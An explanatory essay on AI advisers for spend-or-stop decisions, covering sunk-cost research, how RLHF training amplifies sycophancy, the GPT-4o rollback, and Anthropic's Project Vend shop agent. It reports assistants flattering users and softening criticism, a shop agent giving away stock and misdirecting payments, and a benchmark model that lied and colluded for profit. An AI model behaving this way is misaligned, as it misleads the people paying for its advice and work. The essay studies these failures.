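# The limits of AI advisers on whether to keep spending: advertising campaigns and stop-loss decisions

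## The decision to continue or stop spending

An AI adviser is an assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a person asks for a recommendation. People sometimes ask one about money they have already begun to spend, such as whether a campaign is working, whether to put more money into a plan, or whether to sell a falling share. For example, the owner of a small online shop who has set aside $10,000 for advertising and spent $6,000 of it might ask whether to continue.

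Economists' standard rule is to spend the next sum only if its expected return exceeds that of the best other use of the money. The $6,000 is a sunk cost, which no present choice can recover, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. Arkes and Blumer (1985) write in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that "only incremental costs should influence decisions." Past spending matters only as evidence about what further spending is likely to do.

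Suppose the $6,000 brought 90 sales, and each sale leaves the shop $50 after the cost of the goods. The shop has earned $4,500 and is $1,500 down. If the best other use of the remaining $4,000 is to leave it in the bank, further advertising has to bring in more than $4,000 of margin, which means more than 80 further sales.

| Further sales expected from $4,000 | Margin they bring | Campaign's result if the owner stops now | Campaign's result if the owner continues |
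|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $3,000 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 |
| 100 | $5,000 | −$1,500 | −$500 |

With 60 sales in prospect the owner should stop. With 100 the owner should continue, although the campaign as a whole still loses money, because the last $4,000 earns $1,000 more than it costs. (If a trade fair would turn the same $4,000 into $5,500, the fair wins in either case.)

The past figures help the owner choose between those two forecasts. Ninety sales for $6,000 is about $67 a sale, and at that rate $4,000 would bring 60 sales. So 60 is the forecast to start from. Expecting 100, at a cost of $40 a sale, requires a reason, such as a better advertisement, a holiday season, or a discovery about which customers buy. A good adviser would put most of its effort into examining that reason.

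Ignoring sunk costs sometimes means continuing to spend. Arkes and Blumer describe Thomas Edison's lamp factory, which was running below capacity in the 1880s. Making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to the cost of production, because so much of the cost was already sunk. Despite his associates' objections, Edison made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for less than their full cost, and he profited.

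### An easy sum and a hard forecast

Any current assistant can do the arithmetic above. The difficulty is estimating how many sales to expect, and here it helps to compare the shop owner with a programmer who asks the same assistant for code. The programmer can run tests and see within seconds whether the code passes or fails. If the assistant judged the programmer's design too favorably, the tests will show it.

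The owner has nothing like that. Feedback comes late, because someone who clicks on an advertisement in March may not buy until May. It is also noisy: if the owner had asked after only $600 of spending and nine sales, the cost per sale would have looked just as bad, yet a campaign that exactly breaks even would bring nine sales or fewer in its first $600 about a quarter of the time by chance. A sales count also cannot show whether the advertising caused the sales.

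People can also reasonably disagree about the goal. If a shop owner counts only a customer's first purchase, at $50, another 60 sales bring in $3,000, which doesn't justify the spending. If the owner also counts repeat purchases, and these raise the value of each new customer to, say, $80, the same 60 sales are worth $4,800, which does. Either measure is reasonable, but an owner who switches between them after seeing the results could keep justifying more spending this way indefinitely.

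The outcome also doesn't show whether the advice was right. If the owner stops, nobody finds out what the $4,000 would have brought in. If the owner continues and gets 75 sales, the advice to continue may have been wrong, or it may have been a reasonable risk that didn't pay off.

The owner supplies most of the facts the assistant uses and wants the plan to work. An owner might mention a new advertisement but leave out a competitor's price cut, so even an unbiased assistant could give bad advice.

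Ambiguity of this kind seems to affect people's spending directly. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to put money into marketing a software product. Early results were clear for some people and ambiguous for others, and then everyone got bad news. Only those whose early results had been ambiguous increased their spending. If that holds more widely, some of what looks like stubbornness is a response to figures that do give grounds for hope.

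### How people decide without an adviser

The natural comparison for an AI adviser's mistakes is what people do on their own. The best-known experiment on this is Barry Staw's, from 1976. Business students played an executive at a struggling company with two divisions. They read ten years of sales and earnings figures and gave $10 million of research money to one division. The case then moved forward five years. Half of the students learned that the division they had chosen had declined while the other recovered, and half learned the reverse. They then split $20 million between the divisions as they liked. Another group made only this second decision, with the first already made by someone else.

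Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives figures from Staw's experiment. Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division after bad news and 46.0% (about $9 million) after good news. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the choice.

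Staw's result is famous but shaky. Armstrong and colleagues obtained his case materials and changed the research money to advertising money. Their 79 MBA students reinvested 57.8% after bad news and 58.8% after good news, which shows no escalation. Across seven such comparisons, some about advertising and some about product design, the averages were 54.1% and 55.2%, respectively. The two advertising comparisons with quarterly figures did show differences in the direction Staw found, but chance could easily have produced them.

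Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, repeated the research version of Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found that people simply put more money into the more promising division. They left out a step in which Staw's participants justified their first choice in writing, which may partly explain Staw's result. A preregistered repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

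Armstrong and colleagues also object that the case has no right answer, which seems to methodologists a more serious problem than any failed replication. Readers cannot work out from the case which division will earn more, and in one of their experiments 61% of participants said they wanted more information. The task can show that responsibility and bad news change where people put money, but not that any given student chose badly. The same limit applies to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which gave the task to a language model.

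Arkes and Blumer's experiments give clearer evidence on this point, because in several of them one option is plainly worse. In the best known, the participant is president of an airline company that has spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people asked whether the company should spend the last 10%, 41 said yes. Another 60 people were asked about spending the same $1 million despite the same rival, but with nothing already spent, and only 10 said yes.

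They also ran a test with real money at a university theatre, where the first 60 people to buy a $15 season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the full price, $2 less or $7 less. Everyone held the same tickets to the same plays, but over the first five plays the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average and the two discount groups about 3.3. By the second half of the season the difference was no longer significant.

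Instruction did not obviously help. Economics students who had studied sunk costs in lectures and their textbook that semester did no better on one of the questionnaires than psychology students who had never taken economics. Newer work also finds the effect, though only in a minority of people. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a strictly better one, and 23% kept the worse ticket.

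The plane experiments also tested how people judge somebody else's project, as an adviser would. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 people still wanted to finish the plane. That is fewer than when participants were asked to imagine being the company's president, but human outsiders are evidently not always detached.

People who had already spent the money gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, while people who had not gave it 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate leads people to continue or follows from their decision to do so. Either way, it is a problem for the rule, because the rule depends on an estimate of the expected return. An owner can leave the $6,000 out of the calculation, as the textbook requires, but still be influenced by it and expect 100 sales where a stranger would expect 60. An assistant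 that accepts the owner's forecast will recommend the wrong thing even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Sycophancy and plain over-optimism

One possible reason an assistant might accept the 100 is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, praise them or avoid challenging them beyond what the evidence warrants. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours by what the assistant defers to and how openly it does so. An assistant may defer to a user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). It may do this openly, through agreement and praise, or quietly, through framing, tone and what it leaves out. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open deference on checkable facts, while only one dealt with quiet deference about a user's abilities.

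Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what counts as sycophancy. Abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back had the highest average rating, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Quiet deference, which includes softening or omitting criticism, averaged 0.14, or roughly neutral.

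An assistant's reply may cost the shop owner money even if it contains no flattery. For example, the assistant might offer five ideas for improving the advertisements but never mention that the campaign loses $17 on every sale.

The disagreement also affects test results. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. A claim that a model "is less sycophantic" is therefore little help in judging its campaign advice unless one knows which behaviour the test measured.

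*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable definition here. Sycophancy requires three things: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a view of themselves), the assistant shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. The test for the third is whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error, but warmth alone is not enough. If the owner writes "I think it just needs more time" and the assistant agrees without asking what more time would change, that probably qualifies.

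Honest advisers disagree about campaigns, so the test will often be inconclusive on a single reply. It requires comparing many replies with and without the cue.

Sycophancy depends on a cue about what the user wants to hear, whereas over-optimism is a tendency to forecast better results than actually follow, whoever is asking. Suppose an assistant receives the figures for many campaigns like this one. It predicts 100 further sales on average when the owner presents the figures hopefully, and 80 when a stranger presents the same figures with no sign of what anyone wants to hear. The campaigns bring 60 on average. The 20-sale difference between the two forecasts is sycophancy, and the remaining 20-sale error is over-optimism. Hiding the owner's identity and hopes would remove only the sycophantic part. Correcting the rest requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

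### Calls and rules, advisers and agents

When the owner asks at $6,000 whether to go on, the answer is a stop-loss call: a judgement, made at the time, whether to abandon a losing campaign, project or position. A stop rule is a condition for stopping that someone fixes in advance, such as a price, a cost ceiling or a date. (In trading, a "stop-loss order" is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, which makes it a stop rule in this sense.)

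Before launch, the owner might have written, "Pause if a sale costs more than $60 on average over the first $2,000." At a steady $67 a sale, the campaign would have stopped after 30 sales, with a loss of $500 and $8,000 unspent. Setting the ceiling takes judgement, but the owner does it before there is any loss to regret. Applying the rule then takes only division, so an assistant's tendency to please has little influence unless the owner asks it whether to make an exception. The drawback is that the rule will sometimes stop a campaign that was about to improve.

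It also matters whether the model advises or acts. An adviser makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by raising a campaign's daily budget or placing a trade. The same model can serve in either role. If an adviser wrongly recommends spending the $4,000, no money is spent until the owner follows the advice, and the owner may ask a friend or sleep on it first. An agent with access to the advertising account can make the same misjudgement and spend the money before the owner has read the explanation.

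## Why training makes assistants inclined to approve

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then train it to be an assistant that answers questions. Researchers often trace sycophancy to one stage of this later training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

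### How a rater's choice reaches the assistant

In RLHF, the model first writes two answers to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to prompts. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will pick the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.2 means a chance of about 55%. The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is a rough copy of human judgement, developers also penalise the assistant for moving far from its starting point.

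Training introduces an inclination to approve when raters choose between answers. Suppose the prompt comes from the shop owner with $4,000 left to spend, who thinks the campaign needs more time. In one answer, the assistant agrees and suggests five improvements to the advertisements. In the other, it forecasts only 60 more sales and recommends stopping. The rater decides within minutes and can judge only the text, and a supportive answer tends to read well. If the owner continues and loses another $1,000, that happens weeks later, and nobody goes back to correct the label.

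A rater who has run campaigns may still pick the second answer. Ordinary users are less reliable judges. In one 2026 experiment they rated a more accurate assistant lower, and in another, published in *Science*, they trusted an assistant more when it affirmed them.

### A slight preference with a large effect

Theorists usually study an idealised version of the final step. The assistant maximises its average reward minus β times a measure of its distance from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. This problem has an exact solution:

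new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Now take two answers that are alike except that one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and let the reward model give agreement a bonus of δ. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything the answers share, which leaves:

new odds of agreeing = original odds × exp(δ / β)

If the starting odds are even, with δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, and agreement rises from 50% to about 88%. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real assistant. A score lead of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A barely noticeable preference in the rating data can become a strong tendency in the model, because training keeps shifting probability towards the higher-scoring answer until the penalty for moving balances the gain.

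The next table keeps the same bonus of 0.2 and varies the starting point and β.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

When a model is already nearly certain of the right answer, training changes its answer little unless the training is very aggressive. This protects answers about plain facts, such as the capital of Australia, much more than sales forecasts, where the model has good reason to be unsure.

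Rewarding accuracy can also reduce agreement. If raters can recognise the agreeing answer as wrong and score it 0.3 lower as a result, the net bonus is −0.1 and agreement falls from 50% to 27% at β = 0.1. The same preference for agreement may therefore do no damage in programming, where a failed test exposes the error, but a good deal in campaign advice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (their β is the inverse of the one above). When training pressure is weak, agreement with a mistaken user rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement rise even if correcting answers have the higher average.

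They also show that raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without the reward model learning to favour it. The result depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, which gives heavy weight to lopsided verdicts. Say raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is glaring. The average is then slightly negative, and the reward model learns to favour correction. Glaring mistakes therefore limit sycophancy, but they are rare when users seek advice about a campaign that might or might not recover.

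Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

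So on most of these prompts, preference training pushed towards the truth rather than agreement. But the prompts were quiz questions with known answers. Nobody knows in advance whether the shop's next $4,000 will bring 60 sales or 100, so a reward model is probably less able to favour the honest answer there.

### What raters and users have rewarded

The suspicion about rating data goes back at least to Sharma and colleagues (2023). For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analysed pairs of answers that people had compared for training an assistant. They had a language model label the answers for qualities such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each quality raised an answer's chance of being preferred. As Shapira and colleagues summarise the result, people were more likely to prefer answers that better matched the user's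 beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The theory requires such a preference, although the data are now old and do not prove that it caused any finished assistant's behaviour.

The best-documented failure in a deployed product followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

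The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

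The release checks had the same weakness. The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the users' approval. User approval had also helped to train the model, so any error this caused in training had a good chance of passing the release checks.

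A thumbs-up also differs from a hired rater's choice because it usually comes from the person whose plan is under discussion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds any misconceptions the prompt contains. They have not tested this, but the GPT-4o episode fits it.

### Yes men

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes a human version of the problem. It models a firm that pays a worker to find something out, such as how well a product will sell. The firm cannot check the truth when it sets the worker's pay, so it bases pay on how closely the report matches the manager's impression. This rewards effort because the manager's impression contains some truth, so a worker who investigates will usually come closer to it than one who guesses. But the worker also has some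 idea of what the manager thinks, and can earn more by shading the report towards it.

Stronger incentives make workers investigate harder but also shade their reports more. The firm may therefore do best with weaker incentives than it would otherwise choose, accepting less effort in return for more honest reports.

Most of this carries over to RLHF. The reward takes the place of pay, and a manager who writes "I think it just needs more time" reveals their opinion to the assistant. Weakening the incentive corresponds to raising β, which cuts agreement from 88% to 73% in the table above but also means that the assistant learns less of what raters are right to value. The analogy fails on motive, because Prendergast's worker deliberately slants the report, whereas RLHF can produce the same effect without any intention, by making high-scoring answers more frequent.

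In the model, a worker who doesn't know what the manager thinks can't slant a forecast towards the manager's opinion. This suggests that an owner who wants an independent forecast should ask for one without mentioning their own hopeful forecast.

### Remedies in training

A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from raising agreement above its original rate. In the two-answer example, this penalty equals δ, so subtracting 0.2 keeps the odds even. Shapira and colleagues prove their result but don't train an assistant with the penalty. They do cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

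Penalizing an assistant during training for agreeing with mistaken users is difficult for campaign advice because somebody has to know that the user is wrong. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard because users often convey a view only through how they frame a question. Even a perfect penalty would only return the assistant to the rate of agreement it started with, which may already be too high.

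After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a fuller account, it also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a remedy close to the penalty above. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On its own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model.

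Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude that Claude should not flatter users or be sycophantic. A written principle can guide training without people rating each answer. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of supervision, because it need not inherit raters' biases.

These remedies probably work best on the behaviour that is easiest to see. A grader can spot gushing praise just by reading the conversation, but needs a second forecast to notice that an assistant has accepted, without comment, an estimate of 100 sales when the figures support 60.

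### Optimistic text and long histories

The text a model learns from may also contribute to the problem. Much business writing exists to sell something. Agencies publish case studies of campaigns that worked, and founders of successful companies write more memoirs than founders of failed ones. A model trained on such text might predict that campaigns will recover even before any rater has seen its answers. In the formula, this raises the starting odds. If the model already gives the hopeful answer 70% of the time, the same bonus as before raises that to about 95%.

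This supposition could be wrong, since many people on the web also tell strangers that their business idea is terrible. A convincing test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different shares of success stories and compare their forecasts with real outcomes. If the supposition is right, the error is over-optimism rather than sycophancy, so leaving the user's hopes out of the prompt would not correct it.

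The evidence on conversation history is better. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it suggested no fault at all.

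The models answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
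| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Surprisingly, the profile had much more effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues supplied it with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Some of the effect also doesn't depend on knowing the user. When they filled the history with unrelated synthetic conversations, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

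All five models date from 2025, the sample is small, and a question about a quarrel with a friend is quite different from one about a budget. The researchers also built their own memory profiles, since those in commercial assistants are not accessible for testing. Still, the shop owner is in much the same position as these students, and perhaps a worse one, after months of chats in which the assistant helped to write the advertisements it now has to judge. The owner can easily ask again in a new chat with memory switched off, and the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the effect.

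### A shop that was too kind to its customers

An AI agent's eagerness to please has cost money in at least one well-documented case, although the sums were small. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Anthropic staff persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One of them asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. The agent praised the point and announced a plan to drop the codes, but was offering them again within days. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent priced below cost.

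Some of the agent's failures did not come from granting requests. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests, but also blamed a lack of suitable tools. Without a comparison model that had not received that training, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

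Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer Claude models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the CEO approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. An owner who asks a second chat window to check the first may have the same problem.

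Anthropic got better results from routine procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price and having the inventory system always display what the shop had paid for each item. The agent was still easy to exploit. When Anthropic lent it to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

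In all of this, the agent gave in to whoever it was talking to, and the absent owner paid for it. An adviser's user is the one paying, so an assistant that gives in to please the user also harms them.

Accounts of what came next conflict. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who said a year later that he doubted humans could run the machine much better. Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so. Three months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that an AI-run shop in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast.

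Not all newer models are soft, either. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine in which the final bank balance is the score, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. According to a TechCrunch story reposted in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), Opus 5 lied and colluded in pursuit of profit. An agent scored on its bank balance can evidently behave very differently from one that chats with customers at an office.

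Losing money does not by itself show that an AI agent is trying to please someone. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test, three leading models devised and ran real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 advertised heavily, made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, sold nothing and ranked first with an average loss of $89. Three days is too short to judge a business, but the models' advertising spending differed widely even though no owner was asking them for encouragement.

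## How assistants judge a user's own work

Suppose the shop owner pastes a campaign plan into an assistant and asks for an opinion. An experienced marketer would give the plan 55 out of 100, mainly because it counts on 100 additional sales when past results suggest 60. The assistant's opinion could be too favorable in three ways.

An assistant might score the user's plan 75, about 20 points too high, and inflate everyone else's plans by the same amount, which is general leniency. It might score strangers' plans accurately but raise this one to 65 because the user wrote "this is my plan" or "I really like it". This is feedback sycophancy, a change in an assistant's assessment of work caused by the user saying they wrote it or like it. Or it might mention, in the ninth of twelve comments, that the sales forecast "could be slightly more conservative", and still conclude that the plan is ready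 to launch. Here the assistant has found the main fault but described it too mildly to affect the verdict.

The errors can occur together, but a test that catches one can easily miss the others.

| Error | A test that detects it | A test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | Compare the assistant's marks with experts' marks or later results | Add "I wrote this" and see whether the mark changes |
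| Feedback sycophancy | Change only what the user says about the work | Compare marks with experts' marks on anonymous work |
| Softened criticism | Check whether the verdict follows from the faults listed | Count the faults |

### Generous marks and harsh ones

Researchers measure leniency by having a model and a group of experts mark the same work, and the models often give higher scores. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored assessments of merchants' risk an average of 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked other models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and gave every one a higher score than the examining committee did. The two roughly agreed about style and language. Their scores differed because GPT-4o largely overlooked the many weaknesses that the committee pointed out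 in the legal reasoning.

Good presentation seems to explain part of this. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that a British early-stage investment fund uses to screen start-ups' pitch decks, and it warns that promotional language inflates a model's scores. The system therefore caps the score for factual claims at 60 to 78 out of 100, depending on the company's stage, unless an outside source supports them.

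But some models mark harshly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark work that people at Durham University had already marked. The models gave short physics essays an average of 52.4 out of 100, while the people gave them 66.3. People gave the AI-written essays almost the same average as the human-written ones (66.4 and 66.2), but the models marked the AI-written ones lower, the opposite of what one would expect if models favoured their own kind of writing.

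Leniency also varies by developer. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of conference papers. On rejected papers, ratings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not differ significantly from those of human reviewers, while Google's Gemini gave higher ratings.

A harsh marker is not necessarily a discerning one. Yeadon and colleagues also checked whether the models put the work in the same order as people did, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the essays it was close to 0 for every model. When the researchers showed the models sample scripts with their marks, the models' average rose to 64.0, close to the human one, but the order was no better. Their marks now looked right without distinguishing good essays from bad. (The human markers hardly agreed with each other either,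 with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was no reliable order for the models to match.)

By contrast, models can track human marks well when the task gives them something definite to check. On structured school and textbook questions with definite answers, each model's correlation with human marks was between 0.72 and 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.89 when the model also had the correct solution. On scientific plots, which models and people scored against the same short description of quality, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.91.

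A campaign plan mixes structured questions, such as whether a sale leaves $50 after the cost of the goods, with questions that are more like judging an essay, such as whether customers will like the new slogan. The owner has good reason to trust the assistant more on the profit margin than on the slogan.

Expert scores aren't a firm reference for judging business ideas either. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas, on points such as market size and competitive advantage. The experts disagreed substantially about exact scores but agreed more on the coarser question of which ideas to select. If one marketer gives a plan 55, another might give it 65. An assistant's score of 75 for that plan is therefore only weak evidence of leniency, though the same gap across a hundred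 plans would be much stronger evidence.

### The paired test

Feedback sycophancy is easier to isolate, because the test needs no correct mark. Sharma and colleagues, who also studied what raters prefer, included such a test in a benchmark called SycophancyEval. Applied to campaign plans, it would work like this:

1. Choose a plan and a fixed request, such as "Please comment on this plan."
2. Send both to the model in a new conversation that contains nothing about the author or the user's opinion, and keep the reply.
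3. Send exactly the same text in another new conversation, with one sentence added, such as "I wrote this plan."
4. Ask a judge which of the two replies is more positive. Then swap their order and ask again, because judges can favour whichever reply they read first.
5. Repeat this for many plans, set aside the ties, and work out how often the added sentence came with the more positive reply.

If the sentence has no effect, the result should be about 50%. The quality of the plan cannot explain a higher figure, because both requests contain the same plan.

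A single pair of replies is almost no evidence of favouritism, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next and even a neutral model would give the supposed author the warmer reply half the time. With 20 untied pairs, a neutral model would have only about a 2% chance of favouring the author in 15 or more.

It is debatable whether the added sentence should make any difference. An author probably wants help with revision, so a gentler tone may be reasonable. Someone's liking a poem is also slight evidence that it is good. Neither argument applies much to the shop owner, because liking a plan is very weak evidence of how many strangers will buy, and having written it is even weaker evidence.

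### What Naveed and Fain found

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used SycophancyEval to test GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on arguments, mathematical work and poems. They tested the model with no special instructions and with three system prompts. An "objective" prompt told it to judge claims on their merits, point out flawed assumptions even when not asked and skip unnecessary praise. A mildly sycophantic prompt told it to affirm the user before raising concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one told it never to say that the user was wrong.

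The table gives the share of untied comparisons in which the feedback was more positive with the user's statement than without it.

| User's statement | No special instructions | Objective | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
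| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

When the model had no special instructions, the phrase "I wrote" made its feedback more positive about four times as often as less positive. For "I really like", the ratio was about 18 to 1. Telling the model to flatter barely changed either ratio, which suggests that it already responds to these cues about as strongly as it can by default. One would expect this if training rewards approval.

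The objective prompt roughly halved the distance from 50% for authorship and cut it by about two-thirds for liking, but it did very little about dislike. When the user said they disliked the work, the feedback still became more negative in about 93% of untied comparisons. A user who pretends to hate a plan to get an honest opinion will probably get an unfairly negative one.

Users' saying they liked the work also affected the assistants' judgments more than their saying they had written it. An owner who hides that the plan is theirs but says they are really excited about it removes only the weaker cue.

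The percentages show the direction of the change but not its size. A reply that moves from "promising" to "very promising" counts the same as one that moves from "don't launch" to "launch". The percentages also leave out ties, so 79.5% is the share of changed replies that became more positive, not the share of all replies. If 60 of 100 pairs had tied, about 32 replies would have become more positive and 8 less positive.

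A model, GPT-4o, judged how positive the replies were. If a reply opened with "You've clearly worked hard on this" and then listed the same faults as before, GPT-4o may well have called it more positive, although the assessment had not changed. For a campaign, a better test would ask the assistant for a sales forecast each time, which would show the size of the effect without a judge.

All of these results come from one small model, and the texts did not include business plans. There appear to be few tests on plans and pitches, and Hirota and colleagues and *DealsFlow* examine how to score ideas well, not what happens when users say an idea is their own. It is not known whether "I wrote this" affects a verdict on a business plan as strongly as it affects feedback on a poem.

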